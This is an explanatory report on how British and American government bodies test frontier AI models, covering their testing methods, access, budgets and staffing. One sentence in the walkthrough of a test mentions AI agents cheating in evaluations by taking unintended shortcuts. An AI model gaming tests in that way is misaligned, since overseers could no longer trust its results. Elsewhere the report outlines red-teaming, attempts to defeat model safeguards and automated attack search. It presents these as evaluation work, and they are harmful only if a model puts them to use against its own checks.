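# Staff, Computing and Time Limits on Government Testing of Frontier AI Models

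## What government model testers do and what limits them

Several governments now run technical teams that test frontier AI models for dangers to the public, often before their developers release them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and they can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The teams mainly test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether it can act at length without human oversight. A state tester is a government body that does this work or commissions others to do it. The two main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a centre within the US Department of Commerce. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France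 and Japan.

What a government testing team can find out depends on its staff, its computing power, the access developers give it and the time it has before its findings are due.

### The British and American testers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister reorganised Whitehall and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes*.

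The American testing body has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden, and was placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission weighted towards competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In late September 2026 another executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change that TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes as linguistic. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing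 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is still the more convenient name for the body across all three periods.

Under its current remit, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses foreign systems. Much of the specialist knowledge is elsewhere in the government, so CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS. Slides from March 2026 list its members as including the energy, homeland security and defence departments and the National Security Agency (NIST, 2026). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind,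 Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments.

Neither body has had the legal power to make a developer hand over a model or to stop a release. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the British institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models before release. CAISI's remit includes neither power, and its access rests on memoranda with developers. According to NIST, developers grant privileged access before and after deployment under these memoranda and waive their terms of service, so that government staff may try to defeat a model's protections.

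The British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Two opinion pieces disagree about how far the new powers would reach. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. *Cyber security*, by Miller, who works for a company that monitors its own AI agents, describes a much narrower right to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The secondary legislation could settle much of the difference. MPs were still debating the bill in late November, and at the end of that month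 the government was still "offering" companies the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### One test from start to finish

UK AISI's account of its first year is the fullest public description of how a government tester works. Details will have changed since then, but the order of work it describes is a useful guide.

Staff do much of the work on a test before the model arrives. They write the tasks and run them on publicly available models for comparison. They also draft an outline of the report that covers the background, the methods, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim the results might support. Research directors and outside advisers review all this in advance. The institute calls this practice preregistration and does it because nobody has time to argue about experimental design when a launch is imminent. Preparation takes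 staff time and some computing, but it uses none of the testing window, which is the period between a tester's first working access to a model and the date its findings are due.

The developer then gives the testers access, ideally to two versions of the model. One is the version customers will use, with its safeguards, which are trained refusals and filters that keep it from giving harmful help. The other is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can check the safeguards on the first version, but if it refuses to discuss a pathogen, they learn very little about its knowledge of biology. The AI Security Institute also asked to be able to switch other safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk regularly with the company's engineers and see the results of the company's own tests. Testers depend on the developer for all of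 this. Edwards reports that developers frequently give the American testers models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Next, the testers adapt the suite to the model. This work is called elicitation, and its aim is to get the model to show the most it can do. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so staff try out prompts and settings, and build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, manage files and make repeated attempts. They may also train the model further on the subject under test. They keep the tasks used for this tuning separate from the tasks that count, because otherwise the final score would overstate the model's ability. Staff can agree on a protocol beforehand, but they can't settle the final prompts and settings until they have the model. Elicitation therefore requires skilled staff and takes up days of the testing window.

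The automated runs that follow require mainly computing power. Some ask the model open-ended questions, and a second language model grades the answers against marking schemes written by subject experts. Others test the model as an agent. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, the model is given tools and must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, so a machine can easily check whether it succeeded. Automated tests can cover many subjects at once, but they do not closely resemble ordinary use, and the institute advised against making strong claims based on them alone.

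Red-teaming, in which experts act as adversaries, comes closer to real use than automated runs do. The experts may take the model through the steps of a defined scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far it gets. Expert time is expensive, so red-teaming covers fewer subjects than automated runs, and testers usually try each scenario only once. Human uplift studies are even slower. They compare how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using existing tools, such as internet search, and they require careful design and participants as well as staff.

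Testers then have to read transcripts of what the model did, because a score alone can mislead. An agent may fail because a tool broke, or pass by taking a shortcut they didn't intend. Such shortcuts are common enough that CAISI has published research on how agents cheat in evaluations, as NIST notes. Reading transcripts takes staff time, and agents that work for longer produce longer transcripts.

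After a quality check, the testers send their findings to the developer, before release if the schedule allows, so that it can fix weak safeguards. The developer decides what to do with them. Other parts of the state also receive the findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet lists national security partners and international counterparts.

Few models would get the full range of tests. UK AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress. A light test consists of automated runs and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A standard test takes one to two weeks and adds hand-tuned elicitation, closer reading of individual successes and failures, and some expert red-teaming. An elevated test, with full red-teaming and possibly an uplift study, can take several weeks. Worrying or surprising results at one tier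 trigger the next. The scheme saves a great deal of effort, but if the light test misses a capability, nothing triggers the heavier test that might have found it. UK AISI listed this as an open scientific question.

### Testing capacity and the scarcest input

Testing capacity is how many models a tester can assess, for how many risks and how thoroughly, given its staff, computing, access and time. The definition includes risks and thoroughness because a count of tests alone is easy to inflate. A team could run light tests on thirty models or elevated tests on three, and the better choice depends on what it needs to know.

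A testing body's budget is not a direct measure of its capacity. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Yet it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards. Without knowing how deep those evaluations went, readers cannot tell from these figures which body gets more capacity for its money. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That money will raise capacity only as the institute hires staff and obtains computing, and it does not secure access to models under a voluntary system.

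Legal authority is separate from testing capacity. The Commons committee wants a new regulator, distinct from UK AISI, with powers to pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, while the institute supplies the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's article *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute has had testing capacity without such powers since 2023, and a new regulator could start with full powers but no testing capacity. But a legal right to see models, or to hold back a release until the tests are finished, would give testers access and time that developers now grant voluntarily.

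UK AISI also seems to have a good deal of influence, in the sense that people act on its findings. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham had the institute publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, and he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. That may matter more for public safety than any single evaluation, though it does not increase the number of models the institute can test.

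The four inputs to capacity can only partly replace one another. If they could not do so at all, a tester with enough staff for ten thorough tests a year, enough computing for twenty, and early enough access to finish testing six models would complete six tests, the smallest of the three numbers. Doubling its computing would not raise that total, but early enough access to a seventh model would add one test. Early access is the limiting resource in this example, meaning the input that holds down the total.

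Government testers can partly make up for a shortage of staff, computing or time, though each method has drawbacks and works only up to a point. Automatic grading uses computing to save expert markers' time. CAISI has built a system that searches for successful attacks on models with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates variants and keeps the better ones. This automates some of what red-teamers do by hand. Preregistration moves staff work out of the testing window. UK AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one that the developer will release. That would give testers extra weeks but leave some doubt about whether the two models behave alike, and the institute said that the definition of "similar" was unsettled.

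A tester with ample money but only three days could hire a dozen specialists and rent enough computing to run every automated task many times in parallel. But the specialists would still need time to learn how this particular model responds, and each round of elicitation depends on the results of the last. The tester would not have time for an uplift study. It would produce a light test with excellent statistics but only weak evidence that it had found the model's best performance.

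Another hypothetical tester has a month but receives only the version with safeguards on. Its staff can spend the month looking for ways around the refusals, and they may write a very good report on how strong the safeguards are. Measuring capability is harder, because when the model fails a dangerous task, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards are blocking it. A second month would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. With a helpful-only version, the staff could have spent the first month measuring what the model can do.

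Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. Nothing in their account suggests that the institute lost staff or funds in the meantime. Lack of access was what limited testing of those models, and no spending could have made up for it. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models again, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

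### Three meanings of keeping pace

For government testers, keeping pace with AI developers can mean at least three different things, and a tester can succeed at one while failing at another.

Government testing can be judged partly by its coverage, the share of relevant released models that a state tester has assessed. Coverage is harder to maintain when developers release new or substantially changed models more often. Staffing probably limits coverage, because each additional model needs its own elicitation and people to read the transcripts.

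A test can inform the decision to release a model only if it is finished before release. A later test can still inform ministers and provide a baseline for the next model. For example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it on 16 June 2026 with open weights, which anyone could download and run. The assessment adds to CAISI's coverage, but Z.ai could no longer take back the release. Access and time matter most for finishing before release, and the developer largely controls both.

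The last meaning concerns the tests themselves, which have to be hard enough to measure the newest model. If a model solves every task in a suite, its score shows only the minimum it can do. Tests that are far too hard also fail, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. To address this, UK AISI awarded partial marks and divided long tasks into milestones, so that progress shows up before full success does. Tests of safeguards can also be too easy. According to NIST, security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt their methods. Harder tests take expert staff months to write and check, and nearly all of that work comes before any particular model arrives, so a team that spends every week on the next release will have trouble finding the time.

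## Budgets of state testers and what the money buys

UK AISI has a planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million) for the financial year that began in April 2026. CAISI has operated on about $10 million a year since October 2026. Dollar values for British budgets use the 24 October 2026 exchange rate of £0.7472 to the dollar, from CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

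### Annual funding

The official British figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department until July 2026. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the year starting that month. That October, DSIT (2025) published a longer plan that gives the institute £60 million in each of the following four years, or £240 million in all. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the same total as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

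A footnote to the longer plan says the money is meant "to maintain current operations". The annual figure drops by 9% in cash terms and then stays flat, so inflation would reduce what it buys each year. The plan therefore left little room for testing more models or running longer tests. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide, because it may move money between years or away from programmes that underspend.

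The further £120 million that ministers promised in October 2026 improves the outlook considerably, but it is hard to convert into an annual budget because no period was given. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a period for some items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects, but not for UK AISI's money. If the government spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, UK AISI would have £100 million a year in total. The same package includes up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic, but these go to a separate biosecurity laboratory and don't reduce UK AISI's computing bill.

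In the United States, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million through CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The statement accompanying the 2026 law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, directs NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million may go through CAISI. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* gives the same two amounts. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

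| Body | Period | Annual funding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66M (about $88M) | Allocation of April 2025 |
| UK AISI | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60M (about $80M) | Plan of October 2025 |
| UK AISI | Not stated | £120M in total (about $161M), on top of the plan | Announcement of October 2026 |
| CAISI | October 2023 to September 2024 | $10M | Appropriation |
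| CAISI | October 2024 to September 2026 | About $15M | $10M appropriation plus half the loan each year |
| CAISI | From October 2026 | About $10M | Temporary funding, largely at fiscal 2026 levels |

### Six times or eight times

Press reports differ on how much larger UK AISI's funding is than CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put it at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) put it at about eight times.

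Both comparisons are consistent with the official figures. Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI, including half of the loan, and £66 million is 5.9 times that. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation, and £60 million is 8.0 times that. Most of the difference comes from the loan, which was due to run out in September 2026. Each count is reasonable for its date, because CAISI could still draw on the loan in July but probably not in November.

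Both ratios are only rough guides to how much the two countries spend on testing. The British budget also covers in-house research and more than £15 million in grants, according to the AI Security Institute. CAISI can draw on specialists from other agencies, whose salaries are not included in its $10 million, and the rest of NIST's $55 million pays for related work on measurement. The gap in testing budgets may well be narrower than eight to one.

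The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gets a much larger ratio by comparing testing budgets as shares of total government spending. It calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its testing centre to match Britain's share. This comparison reflects each government's priorities but is a poor estimate of need, since testing a given model costs no more when a larger country pays for it.

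### What a given budget would pay for

The Institute for Progress listed the jobs that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI and priced the staff, computing and programmes each would require. It spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. It priced two versions of the centre. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. An "equipped" version, at $84 million a year, would do every assigned job, test more often and on more subjects, and help the intelligence agencies study foreign AI projects.

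IFP estimates the cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the general federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other internal costs of employing someone. The 1.8 ratio comes from NIST's own budget. IFP then adds support staff, at roughly one for every six to ten technical employees, and a 10% buffer for other overheads. It sets contracts and grants at 10% of the total for personnel and overhead, and computing at 8% of the same total.

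In the equipped version, the four main strands of work cost $52 million before these additions. Developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million. Running tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million, about a sixth of the full $84 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and foreign bodies costs $10.2 million, and bringing AI expertise into government costs $3.5 million.

At $350,000 each, $15 million would pay for about 43 employees, with nothing left for computing. A working centre also needs the other items. If the 10% buffer applies to the whole cost of staff, the calculation reduces to one line:

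Total budget = number of staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

The 1.10 is the overhead buffer, and the 1.18 adds contracts and computing. By that formula, $15 million pays for about 33 people, 28 to 30 of them technical, and leaves about $1 million for computing. The next table applies the formula to other actual and proposed CAISI budgets.

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff if all the money paid for staff | Staff under the formula | Contracts | Computing |
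|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 29 | 22 | $0.8M | $0.7M |
| $15M | Appropriation plus half the loan | 43 | 33 | $1.3M | $1.0M |
| $20M | H.R. 9363 | 57 | 44 | $1.7M | $1.4M |
| $27M | President's request, fiscal 2027 | 77 | 59 | $2.3M | $1.8M |
| $84M | IFP's equipped centre | 240 | 185 | $7.1M | $5.7M |
| $100M | Representative Obernolte's estimate | 286 | 220 | $8.5M | $6.8M |

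These headcounts are rough. The Institute for Progress applies the same salary to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The multiplier of 1.8 already includes internal operating costs, so the extra 10% buffer may count some overheads twice. Without it, $15 million would pay for 36 people instead of 33, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

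The think tank assumes that a suite of tests, once built, can run for many years before needing major updates, so engineers can later move to other work. But its paper opens by describing a significant jump in the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to carry out cyberattacks without human direction. A jump like that may make an existing cyber suite too easy, and the engineers would have to return to update it. If so, the $24.6 million for developing tests is closer to a permanent cost than a temporary one.

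The other assumption is that government can leave most tests of general capability to industry, which IFP thinks already does them well. Neither version of the centre has many staff for these tests, though IFP concedes in a footnote that CAISI would still benefit from running and reviewing them as an independent evaluator. Relying on industry is sensible for routine measurements, where companies have little reason to mislead anyone. It works less well if a general result, such as how long a model can work unaided, is used to decide whether the model should be examined more closely for danger. Checking those results independently would add to both estimates.

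Whether 8% is enough for computing depends mainly on the price of one good test. If a thorough test of a single model used $50,000 of computing, CAISI with $15 million could afford about 20 a year, and the equipped centre about 114. At $500,000 a test, they could afford two and eleven. UK AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheap ones risk understating what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Since the 8% must also cover trial runs while staff develop the tests, it looks low for a centre that wants to run long tests on many models.

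The budget could allow a larger share for computing. Doubling it to 16% would leave a $15 million centre with two fewer than its 33 staff. Raising it to 50% would leave it with nine fewer and provide $4.7 million of computing, nearly as much as the equipped centre would have. That might be reasonable for a team with good automated tests, although fewer people would have to read many more transcripts.

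The British institute's budget provides a partial check on IFP's model. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its budget, so its budget per employee is up to about twice as large. Research grants explain some of the difference, and heavier use of computing may explain more. IFP adds 18% for contracts and computing, and UK AISI probably spends a larger share than that on things other than its own staff.

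### The American proposals

President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for CAISI, close to the price of the limited centre. The Institute for Progress breaks this down into an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad. The administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released, so it does not reflect any change in the need for testing that those models brought about.

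H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, the amount in his broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

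There are two accounts of why the bill stayed at $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that a House rule stops bills from giving agencies more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which for CAISI is $20 million. These accounts could both be true, since the ceiling explains why the committee could not easily adopt a larger number, and Obernolte's remark suggests that he didn't have a firm one to propose.

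Opposition does not seem to be the main obstacle to a larger budget. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to the Associated Press.

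But H.R. 9363 would not by itself fund CAISI. It would authorise spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money through an appropriation. The bill will also lapse if it has not become law by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

The appropriations for fiscal 2027 are late. The government is running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that largely holds agencies at the previous year's funding, until 11 December. As of late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its text for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, until 12 November.

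Trapnell (2026) explains in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another temporary extension is the most likely outcome. If Congress agrees on nothing, funding will lapse for the third time within a year. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for an extension to 31 March 2027 and has asked for exceptions for programmes that can't easily wait. The exceptions Akin describes are for NASA, the military and missile defence. Without its own exception, CAISI would probably receive funding at about its old rate for half of fiscal 2027.

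That delay would matter even if Congress then granted the whole $27 million. CAISI would have used about $5 million by the end of March and would have six months to commit the other $22 million, more than twice its usual appropriation for a full year. It could commit money that quickly to computing and contracts, but hiring takes longer.

The executive branch could also in principle give CAISI more of NIST's research money without waiting for Congress, but other NIST laboratories would lose that money. The Institute for Progress puts NIST's research account at about $1.1 billion and considers roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the flexible money. The House's bill for fiscal 2027 would give NIST's research programmes only $725 million, excluding local community projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee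 Democrats. If 70% of that were also flexible, the increase would take about a seventh of the flexible money.

A Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses could also contribute. Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI or lend it staff, although IFP thinks these smaller measures would not sustain even the limited centre. IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST foundation that could accept money from philanthropies and companies. Donations could help fund fellowships, but if AI developers paid for the tests, CAISI would depend financially on the companies it was testing.

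### Comparison with developers' spending

Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA. UK AISI's £66 million budget for 2025/26 is about 0.7% of that, or less than three days of the company's spending. CAISI's $15 million would cover about eleven hours of that spending.

A developer's operating expenses are a poor proxy for what it spends on safety. They cover the whole business, which makes the gap between state testers and developers look larger than it is. They also leave out the other companies whose models a state tester has to examine, which makes the gap look smaller. Still, if Anthropic spent 1% of its operating expenses on safety testing, that would be $120 million, more than UK AISI's entire budget for the year.

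A company's safety headcount would be a more relevant measure, but it leaves out computing, which can be a large part of the cost. A developer can also raise its headcount without spending more by moving engineers to safety work after an incident, and it can move them back later. Even a published safety budget would need careful reading, because research that makes a model follow instructions reliably improves both its safety and its sales.

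The credits promised to Britain's biosecurity laboratory are worth up to £200 million, more than three times UK AISI's planned budget for 2026/27. Companies normally value credits at the price customers would pay, which may be well above the cost of running the models. The offer is weak evidence about safety budgets, but it suggests that developers could greatly expand a government tester's use of their models at modest cost to themselves, if they chose to and the tester were comfortable accepting the help.

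A state tester probably does not need to spend nearly as much as developers, because the developer has already paid to train the model and the tester pays only to examine it. The US road safety agency, which the Associated Press uses as a comparison, buys cars and crash-tests them but does not make them. A state tester can also concentrate on a few severe risks, use the same tasks on many models and borrow specialists from other agencies.

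Results from UK AISI support this. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found. A team with under 1% of Anthropic's spending therefore found weaknesses important enough for the company to report. The same documents list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, possibly because the British institute has a larger budget. But developers decide what goes into these documents, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments, so the public record may leave out much of CAISI's work.

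Finding some weaknesses is much cheaper than showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For the second task, the tester's budget should be compared with what a capable attacker could spend on getting that one model to do harm. If the attacker can afford more attempts and longer runs than the tester, a failed test doesn't show that the attacker would fail too. If CAISI had $15 million and divided it in IFP's proportions, it would have about $1 million for computing to cover all the models it tested in a year, while a well-funded attacker could spend that much on one model.

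## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in the spring of 2026, while CAISI probably employs a few dozen people in all. Both recruit from the same small pool as AI developers, which pay far more than either government.

### Current headcounts

The British figure comes from DSIT's annual report for the year to 31 March 2026 (DSIT, 2026) and covers only technical staff, so the institute's total headcount is higher. An older figure of "over 30" technical staff dates from about May 2024, when a progress report on the AI Security Institute's website announced a team of more than 30 researchers. The website still displayed that number in March 2026, although the technical team had more than tripled by then.

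CAISI's headcount is less certain, but anything from about 20 to 50 is plausible. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026, including CAISI. If CAISI's share of those positions matched its share of the money ($11 million of about $57 million), it would have about 18. The Institute for Progress's cost model gives about 33 people for a budget of $15 million. If UK AISI employs 150 people in total, the three-to-one staff ratio that Transformer reported would put CAISI below 50.

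The budget submission also asks Congress for 34 more CAISI positions, which could double the centre's size. Judging by their titles, 29 are technical. NIST counts the 34 as only 25 full-time staff in the first year because it assumes it will lose a quarter of the working time while filling them. None of the positions is certain, because CAISI can hardly double its staff while it is on temporary funding at the old rate.

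### Pay in government and at AI developers

NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 a year for most of the new technical posts, depending on the pay band. The maximum on the general federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood. They wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump.

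Federal pay limits have exceptions. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with the approval of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. Total pay, including bonuses, normally cannot exceed $250,600, but OPM can lift that limit for a few jobs through "critical position pay".

UK AISI has its own exception, a "technical allowance" paid on top of base salary. Its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, offers £65,000 to £145,000 including the allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay. The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

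| Post or limit | Annual pay | Approximate dollar value |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$100,000 |
| UK AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $114,000–$127,000 |
| UK AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$154,000 |
| UK AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $167,000–$181,000 |
| UK AISI, level 7 | £145,000 | $194,000 |
| CAISI, lower band for most new technical posts | $143,913 | $144,000 |
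| CAISI, higher band for most new technical posts | $169,279 | $169,000 |
| General federal scale, 2025 maximum | $195,200 | $195,000 |
| Normal federal maximum with bonuses, 2025 | $250,600 | $251,000 |

The maximum advertised British salary is within about $1,000 of the top of the general American pay scale, so the two governments pay senior technical staff about the same.

Developers pay several times as much. Salvador and colleagues put median pay for software engineers at over $500,000, citing Levels.fyi, a site that collects pay reports from employees. Their citation links to the site's page on Anthropic, so the figure probably describes a leading AI developer better than the software industry. It also isn't specific to people who test models. The brief also mentions a reported offer of up to $1.5 billion from Meta, but that is a poor guide to what an evaluation engineer could earn.

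The $500,000 is a total, and how much of it is salary matters to someone considering a government job. Suppose that a senior evaluation engineer at a developer receives this as $300,000 in salary and $200,000 a year in shares. The next table compares that package with CAISI's higher band and the middle of UK AISI's level 6, leaving out bonuses and pensions.

| | Developer (assumed split) | CAISI | UK AISI |
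|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $300,000 | $169,000 | $174,000 |
| Shares | $200,000 | None | None |
| Total | $500,000 | $169,000 | $174,000 |
| Shortfall in salary | – | $131,000 | $126,000 |
| Shortfall in total | – | $331,000 | $326,000 |

The engineer would give up about $130,000 a year in cash and $200,000 in shares. Losing the cash would immediately make it harder to pay a mortgage. The value of the shares is much less certain, because a private company's stock can be hard to sell and its price may change a great deal before the employee can sell. The total loss at CAISI would be $131,000 if the shares became worthless and $531,000 if they doubled in value. If the developer instead paid $200,000 in salary and $300,000 in shares, the cash loss at CAISI would be only $31,000, and nearly all of the sacrifice would depend on the developer's future share price.

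A 50% bonus would raise the CAISI engineer's pay almost exactly to the $250,600 limit, assuming the limit applies to NIST's pay bands as it does to the general scale. That would close about 62% of the salary gap in the main example, but only a quarter of the gap in total compensation. Government can make the cash loss tolerable for some people, but it can't offer anything comparable to the shares that companies give their staff.

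When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, backed more resources for CAISI in July 2026, he said that experts in testing and evaluation are particularly hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty".

More money would help CAISI create posts. It would do less to raise each person's pay, because the federal limits would still apply, although CAISI could afford more bonuses. Raising the pay of 20 engineers from $169,000 to the limit would cost about $1.6 million a year, a sixth of CAISI's $10 million appropriation.

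Salvador and colleagues propose a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme, modelled on a Pentagon scheme, that would let an agency head hire up to 20 AI specialists outside the usual procedures and pay ranges. But if CAISI hired 20 people at $500,000 each, their pay would use up its entire appropriation. Creating a few such posts for the scarcest specialists would be more realistic, though colleagues doing similar work for a third of the money might resent it.

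### Hiring procedure, vetting and divestment

The America First Policy Institute names pay, slow hiring and the low standing of government work as three obstacles to recruiting technical staff. In ordinary federal recruitment, agencies must rank candidates by rigid rules and conduct a set number of interviews. Strong protections against dismissal also make managers reluctant to take risks in hiring.

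Agencies can already skip most of the usual hiring steps for technical AI roles, because OPM has granted them "direct-hire authority" until 2028. Salvador and colleagues give two advertised jobs as examples, "Senior Cyber Offense Specialist" and "AI Standards Architect". Both titles are among the posts NIST wants to fill at CAISI, so the centre probably uses the authority already. Even so, Salvador and colleagues concede that attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting them.

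Their account of low standing explains CAISI's difficulties less convincingly. They blame diversity programmes and a complacent bureaucracy, and cite a survey in which only 47% of federal workers thought the government recognised differences in performance. But the survey covers the whole federal workforce, and CAISI is a small, unusual office whose technical talent Transformer describes as among the strongest in Washington.

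Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. He also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels, although well intended, can make it harder to spot niche technical talent. Hiding names is a problem when a candidate's best evidence is well-known research published under their name. The institute has piloted a "Class Approvals" scheme, which speeds up hiring but keeps interviews and oversight.

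Nationality rules differ sharply between the two countries. CAISI employs only US citizens, who must normally work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST. This excludes foreign nationals working at American developers, however experienced they are. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest researcher arrangements, which might let some outsiders contribute without becoming federal employees.

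UK AISI can offer some jobs to people of any nationality. For the red-team post, it requires a criminal record check and the basic government clearance, and strongly prefers candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check. AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advertisement from August 2026, requires the higher SC clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The institute sponsors the clearance application, so people new to government can apply, but anyone who moved to Britain recently usually can't get the job. Wallich said that vetting is slow and can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. UK AISI may therefore be unable to use an excellent foreign researcher it has hired on some of its most sensitive work.

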